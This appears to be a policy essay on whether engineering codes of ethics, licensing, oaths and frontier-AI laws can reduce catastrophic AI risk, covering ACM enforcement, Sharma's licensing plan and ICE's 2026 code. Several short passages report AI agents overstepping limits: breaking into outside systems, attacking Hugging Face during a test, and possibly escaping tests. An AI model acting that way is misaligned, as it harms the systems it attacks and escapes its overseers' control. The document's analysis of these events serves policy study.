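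Seven vignettes came from questions that programmers posted online, and four came from an older study of business students. They covered topics such as reporting problems, collecting users' data and being honest with customers. The researchers preferred dilemmas that had divided a pilot group, because people can usually handle easy ones without a code.

There was no statistically significant difference between the two groups' answers on any vignette, among either students or professionals. Excluding two students who had barely looked at the Code did not change this result.

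One vignette resembled the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen's software detected official emissions tests and made cars run more cleanly during them. Of the professionals who had seen the Code, 21 out of 49 chose to write software that would evade a test, as did 21 of the 56 who hadn't seen it. (The published table labels the answers only A and B, but too many students chose B for that to be the dishonest one.)

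Afterwards, 19 students said they had recognised the Volkswagen story, and none of them had chosen to write the software. Other students were significantly more willing to write it (p = 0.013). Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the same comparison wasn't possible for professionals. The researchers suggested that well-known failures might influence developers more than a code does. That is plausible, but the students who recognised the story may have cared more about ethics in the first place, and they also knew how badly it had ended for Volkswagen.

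### What the experiment could not show

The control group also received a reminder about ethics, so the experiment compared the ACM Code with a general appeal to high standards. The Code might have looked more useful if the control group had received no reminder.

The groups were also small, with 49 and 56 professionals. If opinion on a vignette is evenly split, a difference between groups of that size has to reach about 19 percentage points to be statistically significant. The study's test was stricter because it corrected for multiple comparisons. On the vignette about reporting a problem, 71% of professionals who saw the Code chose the more popular answer, compared with 59% of those who didn't. That 12-point gap could be a real effect, but with 11 vignettes it could easily be chance.

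McNamara and colleagues measured what people said they would do after reading the Code once. The experiment did not include colleagues who took the Code seriously or a manager who wanted to ignore it. The researchers also chose hard cases, on which careful readers of the Code might disagree, and none of the cases involved a catastrophe. The result is good evidence that showing developers the Code has no large immediate effect, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a code that people learn as students and discuss at work for years.

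Nobody appears to have repeated McNamara and colleagues' experiment with the ACM Code, or tried it on people who build frontier models. The researchers modelled their experiment on a 1998 study, which found that a code had no significant effect on business students. But they also cite six studies from outside software development in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code.

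*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) that may explain the disagreement. According to the paper, the meta-analysis found that having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built the code into their culture and actively enforced it.

### How employees use codes

Evidence from interviews is similarly mixed. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which Mark Schwartz interviewed 57 people about business codes of ethics. Fewer than half of the codes influenced behaviour. Schwartz found that employees could treat a code as a rulebook, a signpost, a shield, a fire alarm or a club. Using it as a shield seems most relevant to an engineer whose manager wants to release a dangerous model, because she can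 point to the code when she refuses.

Gogoll and colleagues doubt that codes can guide even software engineers who want guidance. Because the values in codes are so general, engineers may pick whichever value suits them, or decide by instinct and look for a justification afterwards. The researchers instead want development teams to discuss ethical problems as part of their ordinary work.

They also point out that managers have usually decided whether to build a product before developers start work on it, which limits what codes and team discussions can change. A team might agree on the safest way to train a model but have no say in whether the company trains it. The researchers still say engineers have a duty to check whether managers have overlooked a major ethical problem.

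Software companies seem to give developers little practical help in applying ethical principles. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) summarises interviews in which Vakkuri and colleagues asked companies what steps they took to follow such principles. Some companies disregarded professional ethics, and developers lacked tools for applying the principles. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025), a survey of AI development teams, cites more recent research that also found a shortage of comprehensive guidelines and tools.

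### What engineers learn about their duties

Engineers may not learn much about their duties as students either. Goldenkoff and Cech interviewed 62 master's students in electrical and computer engineering at a large US university for *Left on their Own*. Most were worried about AI, especially about misuse such as scams, misinformation and military applications. But more than half felt ill-equipped to deal with an ethical problem at work, and many had never considered that they might face one. Some said they would tell their managers, but most didn't know what they would do if their managers dismissed the concern, which is when the codes' duties to report matter most.

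In a survey of more than 500 practising engineers, Cech and Finelli found that about a third had never received any training in their responsibilities to the public. Those who had received it as students were 30% more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and 52% more likely to have acted on one, according to The Conversation's *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?* The survey can't prove that the training caused these differences, because engineers who already cared about ethics may have been more likely to choose such classes or remember them.

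*Learning to prioritize the public good*, the academic paper on the survey, reports the most discouraging result for professional societies. Classes in engineering degrees seemed to have a lasting effect, but training through workplaces or professional societies had comparatively little. The survey covered practising engineers in general and the interviews covered students at one university. Neither shows how much training frontier model developers receive, and some of these developers never took an engineering degree.

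### How a complaint to ACM proceeds

Enforcement is the other condition the meta-analysis identified. Anyone who thinks an ACM member has broken the Code can complain to its Committee on Professional Ethics. Under the procedures ACM published in 2022, the complaint should name the principle at issue and usually must arrive within 180 days of the violation. If the committee's chair decides to pursue it, ACM interviews the people involved, examines the documents they provide and tries to finish within six months.

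If the chair finds a violation, the penalty can be a letter of admonishment, a ban from ACM's conferences or publications, suspension, or expulsion. Members who dispute it can have a hearing before ACM's Council, where three-quarters of all Council members must agree both that a violation probably occurred and on the penalty. ACM now also has an Appeals Committee, whose decision is final.

ACM's complaint process would work badly in a case involving a dangerous AI system. ACM can't force an AI company to hand over its records. A dangerous ability might go unnoticed past the 180-day deadline for complaints, although the chair can accept late ones. ACM can also decline or postpone a case that is the subject of a lawsuit or government investigation, and a serious AI accident would probably lead to both. Each complaint has to be about a particular member, but hundreds of people may have contributed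 to the system.

ACM receives only 5 to 10 complaints under the Code each year and investigates 2 to 5 of them, according to Communications of the ACM's *Disclosure Committee Report* (2023), though a table in the same article gives 5 to 10 investigations. The complaints amount to at most about one a year for every 10,000 members. The article's example of a violation is a conflict of interest at an event that ACM doesn't run.

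The best-known case also concerned academic publishing. In June 2021 the Council voted unanimously to expel a professor of computer engineering who had repeatedly subverted peer review. *Upholding ACM's Principles*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that he had given his student reviewers' names and scores and arranged favourable comments on the student's paper. ACM also banned him from its publications until 2036. Don Gotterbarn, one of the Code's drafters, told Xconomy in 2018 that ACM had also disciplined or expelled some members under the 1992 version, but "It didn't happen a lot."

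The IEEE's bylaws allow it to censure, suspend or expel members. IEEE (2022) lists the stages of the process, which ends with a decision by the Board of Directors. IEEE Spectrum's *Notice to Membership* (2023) announced that the board had suspended a member for five years for breaking the clause on harassment, but didn't describe what he had done.

Neither society appears to have publicly disciplined a member for harm caused by a system they built. They may have done so privately, since ACM usually keeps its findings confidential. Communications of the ACM reported that when a committee proposed telling more people about serious cases, lawyers warned of a "significant" risk of a defamation claim. Confidentiality protects people from lasting damage over minor mistakes, but it also prevents other developers from learning from the cases.

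A state licensing board has much more power over an engineer than ACM has over an AI developer, who can keep doing the same job after being expelled. After two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of two of the engineers responsible for the design, so they could no longer practise there as professional engineers.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

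Mittelstadt thinks weak enforcement is one of several reasons why ethical principles are likely to achieve less in AI than in medicine. AI development, he argues, lacks four things that help medical ethics to work:

- **Common aims.** Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better. AI companies and their employees owe their main duties to shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of the people a system affects.
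- **A professional history.** Medicine learned what good conduct requires over centuries, partly from its worst failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed the Nazis' experiments on prisoners. The ACM and IEEE codes are short and theoretical by comparison.
- **Proven methods.** Hospitals have ethics committees, detailed policies and past cases to turn principles into decisions. AI developers often have to work out for themselves what a word like "fairness" means, and they may disagree.
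- **Accountability.** A negligent doctor can lose a lawsuit and a licence. The ACM and IEEE can at most expel a member.

He concludes that principles may falsely reassure the public and give governments a reason not to regulate. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, is harsher, calling such principles meaningless, isolated and "toothless".

Mittelstadt's argument about aims is weaker for extinction than for the problems he had in mind, such as unfair decisions and loss of privacy. A company can profit from a biased system, but human extinction would kill its shareholders too. Companies and the public could still disagree about how much risk to take, though, and each company may fear losing to a rival more than it fears a disaster.

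The lack of history is more worrying for catastrophic risk. The medical profession reformed itself after terrible events, but nobody would be left to make reforms after human extinction, so AI developers would have to learn from smaller failures, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. The students who recognised Dieselgate give some reason to hope that this could work.

Developers also have better methods than they had in 2019, including tests for dangerous abilities and early forms of safety cases. These are still far less proven than medicine's, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report show.

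Another reply is that principles can be useful without being specific. Medical students who hear "do no harm" throughout their training may become more alert to harm, and more willing to follow detailed rules that reflect the principle, even though it doesn't tell a doctor whether to help a dying patient end their life. ACM similarly wants its Code to become part of the technology industry's "ethical ambience", according to Xconomy. This is a reasonable aim, and an experiment in which people read the Code once could not test it. But developers would have to come across the Code much more often than they seem to now. Only 39 of the 105 professionals in the 2018 experiment already knew that ACM had a code of ethics.

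Mittelstadt doesn't want to abandon professional ethics. Among other things, he recommends licensing the developers of high-risk AI, and paying more attention to the ethics of companies, because developers "will always be constrained by the institutions that employ them". The second recommendation has made more progress, through laws that apply to AI companies.

### Duties that fall on companies

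Three US states now have laws on the safety of the most capable AI systems. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares these laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the audits. The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to carry out. Reuters reported their deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

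| Measure | Main duties of large AI developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration is open |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
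| White House accord of September 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire outside auditors | Voluntary; both due by 31 December 2026 |

These measures avoid some of the codes' weaknesses. They apply to a company whether or not its engineers belong to a professional society, and they cover decisions that no single engineer controls. The state laws also carry penalties. But New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, and the law covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue. The publicity might harm a company more than the fine.

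The audits could matter more than the fines, because an outsider would check what the company says about itself. No state law requires an audit before 2028, and Congress could still override the state laws. Under the White House accord, companies should have auditors by the end of December, a month before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due. Companies write their own safety frameworks, and an auditor who only checks whether a company follows a weak framework won't make the company much safer.

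The laws can strengthen an engineer's position, though they don't replace her own duties. California requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish. If a framework requires a pause after a dangerous test result and her managers continue training, they may be breaking the law as well as company policy.

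## How would the codes have to change?

The gaps in the codes suggest seven amendments. The ACM, the IEEE and the NSPE don't appear to have proposed a clause on catastrophic AI risk, so some of the amendments are based only on a reading of the codes' current wording. Others have supporters or precedents. The revised code of Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE, 2026) has a rule on future generations. The campaign declaration *Say No To Reckless AI* calls for governments and companies to control AI much more strictly. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Chinmayi Sharma (2025) explains how a licence could protect engineers who refuse dangerous work.

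| Gap | Possible change | Has anyone proposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of catastrophe or irreversible harm | Give extra weight to harm that nobody could repair | No, it only follows from reading the codes |
| Unclear whether future people count | Add a duty to future generations | ICE already has one |
| The ACM Code's firmest stop applies only to deployment | Extend it to training, testing and internal use | Partly: *Say No To Reckless AI* demands review before development, but not through codes |
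| No general burden of proof or risk limit | Require evidence of safety before each step | Wasil and colleagues, for regulators |
| Developers judge their own risks | Require review by outsiders | The IEEE's 2016 committee on advanced AI, as advice |
| No named recipient for warnings | Publish a list of competent authorities | No, it only follows from reading the codes |
| Weak protection for refusal | Forbid retaliation and back the rule with law | Sharma, through licensing |

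### Writing the amendments

ACM's task force declined to write principles for particular technologies because it wanted the Code to last. A clause on irreversible harm would be consistent with that choice, since it would apply equally to AI and to an engineered virus. With it, ACM could tell members to give special weight to such harm, including mass death, extinction and the permanent loss of human control. An engineer whose manager called a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction "small" could then reply that it has to meet a stricter standard.

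Some critics fear that focusing on extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. After the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, four British academies, including the Royal Academy of Engineering, called in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* for systems to mitigate both the immediate effects of AI and longer-term concerns about existential risk. The conflict is smaller for codes than for research budgets. Outside review and protection for people who refuse work would be as useful to an engineer who finds that a hiring system discriminates as to one who finds that a model can help make a weapon.

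ICE's rule on future people is a good starting point. ICE members must have full regard for the public interest, particularly health and safety, and for "the wellbeing of future generations". ICE's code covers the environment in a separate rule, so the duty to future people is broader than the NSPE's recommendation on sustainable development. But a duty to protect people's wellbeing doesn't clearly include a duty to ensure that they exist. A society that wanted its code to cover extinction would have to add that second duty explicitly.

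Extending the duties to training is harder. ACM could change "it should not be deployed" in Principle 2.5 to "it should not be trained, tested or deployed". Taken literally, this might stop a student from training a toy model, so the rule needs a threshold. It could apply only to systems that developers expect to be much more capable than any they have already contained. *Say No To Reckless AI* instead calls for review before development of highly autonomous systems whose "controllability is not obvious". This threshold is vague, but it means that uncertainty triggers the review instead of excusing developers from it.

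The campaigners also want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A professional society could turn this into a duty to refuse such work. That would probably not satisfy the campaigners, because they ask for independent oversight and reject "industry self-regulation".

A society could address the burden of proof by extending the Software Engineering Code's "well-founded belief" test from approving software to starting a training run. Any numerical limit should go in a technical standard that the code tells members to follow, because methods for testing models change much faster than codes do. ACM took 26 years to replace its 1992 code. ICE lets its members use AI only if this is justified, proportionate to the risk and clearly beneficial compared with other methods. That rule is for civil engineers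 who use AI tools, but a developer could likewise ask whether a less capable model would do the job.

An individual has to be able to fulfil any duty to obtain outside review. Most engineers can't give an outsider access to their company's model, but they can ask for a review and withhold their approval until it is done.

A society also can't create an authority with the power to stop a training run. But it could list the bodies in each country that accept warnings about AI, and advise members in confidence on which to choose. ICE members must promptly notify their employer or the "relevant authority" of a genuine concern, but only if whistleblowing law or something similar protects them. This condition spares members from choosing between the code and their jobs. For AI developers, the same condition would remove the duty in many of the cases that matter most, because the law still leaves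 many warnings unprotected.

ICE members must also support a colleague who raises such a concern in good faith. A similar clause for AI developers would be worth having, but it would bind only managers who belonged to the society. It would probably take a law to make employers accept an engineer's refusal.

### Sharma's plan for a licensed profession

Sharma argues that AI often does harm because of bad engineering decisions, which companies have little reason to prevent. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, developers produced hundreds of AI tools for hospitals within months, including some that they built, tested and deployed within four weeks. Researchers who evaluated the tools concluded that none was ready for real patients. Under Sharma's plan, a basic error in a life-or-death product would be malpractice, and the engineer responsible could lose the right to practise.

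Professions have usually started with university courses. Graduates then formed associations that wrote semi-formal standards, and the profession later gained control over who could practise. AI engineering already has degree courses, but few require students to study safety, security or ethics. Sharma would make these subjects compulsory.

The US government would then set up a federal licensing board that included members of the public. States license most professions, but this board would be federal because AI products cross state borders. It would first decide what counts as AI engineering. Training a model would count, but Sharma would let the board decide whether compiling the data or testing the model also counts.

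Next, the board and professional associations would write detailed technical and ethical standards. Sharma calls the ACM Code "threadbare" compared with medical guidelines. Her model is the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, which took thousands of experts six years and went through field tests and public scrutiny. Tribunals would hear complaints from colleagues and the public, and could impose penalties ranging from extra training to loss of the licence. Sharma accepts that this could take years.

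**The standard of care.** A jury in an ordinary negligence case may decide that a whole industry's habits are careless, but in a malpractice case it has to respect what competent members of the profession customarily do, as other experts describe it. Courts won't apply the malpractice standard to AI engineers unless the engineers have a licence that depends on following mandatory standards. Sharma presents the malpractice standard as a benefit for careful engineers, because it would protect them from misguided lawsuits and leave room for minority opinions that have responsible support.

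This part of the plan could backfire for catastrophic risk. If every leading company trains models that nobody knows how to control, doing so is customary, and an engineer could cite that as a defence. The standard would make AI safer only if the profession's written rules were stricter than its common practice.

Engineers would also owe a duty to people who never hired them. Courts once feared that such claims would become unmanageable, but they now let some third parties sue professionals for malpractice, and a professional can't escape this liability by contract. Sharma expects engineers to avoid any conduct that might lead to a claim. Liability may therefore prevent some disasters, but it couldn't compensate anyone after an extinction, and no insurer could pay for millions of deaths. The tribunals seem more useful for such disasters, because they could punish an engineer for a near miss.

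AI developers work in large teams, where each person can blame someone else. Sharma bases a solution on the 1981 walkway collapse in Kansas City. An engineer involved argued that each member of the design team was responsible only for their own part. ASCE's conduct committee instead held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would likewise make whoever gives final approval to an AI product responsible for everything from the training data to the safety tests.

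**Refusing an order.** A hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would make the care negligent. Sharma thinks a licence would give AI engineers the same defence. If the profession prohibited the open release of highly capable models, for example, Meta couldn't force its engineers to release one. Employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance, which would give managers a reason not to give such orders. In an October 2026 interview with Gosier, Sharma added that the profession's own association would investigate misconduct and protect its members.

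### Does the plan cover rogue AI agents?

Sharma mentioned rogue agents only briefly in the article, as a long-term threat, and noted that the technology did not exist yet. Most of her examples were of scams, biased systems and chatbots that encouraged people to harm themselves. By the time of the interview, OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, sooner than she had expected. In the interview, she repeated her call for a licensed profession.

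Sharma would exempt research labs and open-source communities from the licence because they aren't building products for the public, just as a medical researcher in a laboratory isn't practising medicine. She allows that other rules for them may be justified. This exemption matters more now than it did in 2025. An AI company could argue that an experimental model it had no plans to sell was research, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, not while customers were using them. To cover loss of control, the licence would have to apply to all work on sufficiently capable models, even those not meant for the public.

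### Objections to licensing

Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers, because the field is young and has no consensus on standards. Sharma replies that these are reasons to create a profession, which would force the field to mature. No profession has complete standards, and doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, but a profession can still prohibit the worst behaviour.

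This is a good reply for ordinary errors. A rule against testing a dangerous model on a computer with open internet access doesn't require a finished science. The reply is less convincing for systems that nobody yet knows how to control, since medicine improved its standards partly by learning from patients who died. If the science doesn't exist, the only honest standard may be that engineers should not build the system yet. A board would need a lot of independence to adopt such a rule, and a weak board could do harm by licensing people for work that nobody can do safely.

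Licensing may also protect the people and companies already in the field from competition. Sharma notes that nearly a third of American workers are in licensed professions, and that cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She suggests appointing as many non-practitioners as practitioners to the board, and letting a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the standards. She also relies on a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that state licensing boards can face antitrust claims, but that ruling may do less to restrain the federal board she wants.

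Sharma would license individuals rather than companies, so an engineer could take the licence to a start-up, which answers part of the objection. The cost of training the largest models probably keeps out far more competitors than an exam would. The bigger danger is that the few people who understand these models mostly work for the companies that build them, and many own shares in those companies. If they wrote the standards, they might mistake their employers' current practices for good ones.

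Developers could also move abroad, or lose ground to competitors who are already there. Sharma doesn't expect the United States to slow down unless rival countries agree to do the same, because Chinese companies are producing comparably powerful models. A country could require a licence for any AI product sold to its residents, wherever the developer is based. That would cover a foreign company that wanted customers there, but not one that trained a dangerous model and didn't release it abroad. Licensing can't solve that problem without an international agreement. Codes apply abroad more easily than licences, since ICE's rules cover members wherever they practise, but they have much less force.

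The remaining objection is that engineers carry out decisions that executives make. If the law required a licensed engineer to approve each large training run, executives could still set company strategy, but they couldn't start a run alone. They might look for a more compliant engineer, who would risk their own licence by agreeing. ITPro's *'Unethical' tech leaders should be struck off like negligent doctors* reports that BCS, the British Computer Society, would go further and apply the same standards to anyone in a senior IT role, including the leaders of companies that run critical infrastructure. BCS has separately recommended that organisations' published policies on the ethical use of AI apply to chief executives too. An ethics policy is much weaker than a licence, but registration for leaders would address the objection directly.

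### Oaths and voluntary registers

Lighter measures could start sooner because they don't need a new law. The simplest is an oath, which Thompson proposes for the technology industry in *It's time tech professionals had a standard to adhere to* (2026). (Sharma's "oath" is shorthand for a whole system of licences and tribunals.) A promise to do no harm would probably change little by itself, because the evidence that reading a code affects decisions is weak. Sharma acknowledges that some developers might say they already put society first, since they expect AI to cure diseases. They could take the oath sincerely without changing what they do.

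A more specific oath might work better. If an engineer had publicly promised not to work on a large training run without outside review, colleagues could tell whether the engineer had kept the promise. Fewer people would take such a demanding oath, but their signatures would mean more.

A voluntary register adds a check on competence. The Institute of Science and Technology (2024) has set one up that accredits AI professionals. Employers and the public can see who has met a recognised standard, but people who aren't on the register can still build AI. BCS complained of the same weakness in remarks reported by UKAuthority, saying that it can discipline its members but "can't stop people from practising". It therefore wants the government to make chartered status a licence to practise in key areas such as AI, with regular renewal to ensure that people stay competent.

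The public seems to support registration. In a YouGov survey of 2,202 British adults for BCS in summer 2025, 82% thought IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered and meet independent standards of competence and ethics (Global Government Forum, *UK public sector IT professionals should be held to same high standards*, 2025). Three-quarters said such measures would make them trust an IT professional more. BCS, which would gain influence from a larger register, described the support as "irrefutable". That is too strong, because it is easy to agree that experts should be accountable when a question doesn't mention what this would cost. The result suggests that voters wouldn't oppose registration, but not that they would make it a priority.

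A register could have more effect if customers required suppliers to use registered engineers. For example, a government could buy AI systems only from companies where a registered engineer had approved the safety evidence. This would give companies a reason to employ registered engineers without making registration compulsory for everyone.

### The British Computer Society's position

BCS shows that a society can support professional standards without believing in extinction risk. Its 2023 open letter, published as *Sign our open letter on the future of AI*, begins by denying that AI is an existential threat, then calls it a force for good if people make the right decisions about developing and using it. The signatories thought Britain could lead in setting professional and technical standards for AI jobs, supported by a code of conduct, international collaboration and well-funded regulation.

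The letter's denial is stronger than its argument. If the good outcome depends on making the right decisions, wrong decisions could lead to a bad one, and the letter gives no reason why that outcome couldn't be catastrophic. BCS's chief executive at the time, Rashik Parmar, said the letter showed that Britain's technology community didn't believe in a "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords" (BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good*). But a model doesn't have to be evil to do great damage, and people could also misuse it. More than 1,370 people signed the letter, according to Fortune (2023), which shows that the view had support. The number can't show how common the view was, because BCS had asked people to endorse a text it had already written.

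BCS also opposed a halt to AI development, arguing that it wouldn't work and would help bad actors gain an advantage, according to AI Magazine's *Chartered Institute for IT declare AI as a "force for good"*. This is a reason to doubt a pause that only careful developers would observe, but not to reject the standards in the letter, which developers could follow while continuing their work.

By September 2026, BCS was making its case with examples that looked much more like loss of control. In a speech in Edinburgh, its deputy president, Emma Logan, cited the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). Logan said other professions had acquired qualifications, codes and oversight because society learned, "sometimes painfully", what happens without them. In her view, professionalism sometimes requires people to challenge something,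 even if doing so is awkward. She also reported that four out of five BCS members wanted recognised ethical training or certification in AI.

BCS does not appear to have withdrawn the 2023 letter, but Logan's argument doesn't depend on its withdrawal. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible can still want a qualified person to check whether an AI agent can escape from a test.

BCS has begun with people who check AI systems rather than those who build them. It leads a consortium on AI assurance, which the government launched with it in June, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). The consortium aims to build trust in AI and help the economy grow, so reducing catastrophic risk isn't its main purpose. But a profession of independent assessors could eventually provide the outside review that the codes lack. It might also be easier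 to establish than a licence for developers, because companies that buy AI already want someone to check suppliers' claims.

### The Institution of Civil Engineers' 2026 code

ICE's revision is a recent example of a professional society adding AI to its code. Its trustee board approved the changes on 24 March 2026, with immediate effect, and ICE (2026) announced them in April. The ethics committee had studied other professional bodies' codes and taken account of members' concerns. (ISC2, a body for cybersecurity professionals, also introduced a new code in March, partly because of challenges from AI, as Milburn (2026) reports.)

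In its new guidance, ICE tells members that they can't delegate accountability to AI. They must disclose how much they have used it, and anyone who interprets its results must understand its limitations and risks. Supervisors must pay particular attention to AI-assisted work. Members should choose data carefully to avoid introducing or amplifying bias.

All these rules treat AI as a tool that civil engineers use. They would help prevent a badly designed bridge, but the code has no rules for people who build advanced AI and doesn't mention catastrophe or loss of control. ICE's revision shows that a society can write specific duties about AI, but the ACM and the IEEE couldn't simply copy its text.

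Two of ICE's more general provisions would be useful to AI developers. Members must innovate responsibly and should pay particular attention to "unknowns", including the chance that a new technology won't perform as expected. They also shouldn't increase risks to anyone's health, safety or welfare "in their pursuit of commercial competitiveness". Both provisions are in the guidance notes, but ICE warns that members who ignore the guidance are likely to breach a rule.

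The provision on competitiveness could be especially valuable, because competition is one of the main reasons AI developers give for continuing work they consider dangerous. An engineer who skipped a safety test so that the company could release a model before its rival would clearly break the provision, but one who skipped the test because they thought the rival's model would be more dangerous could claim a safety motive. A version for AI developers would have to deal with this defence, perhaps by requiring anyone who uses it to show an independent reviewer their evidence about the rival.
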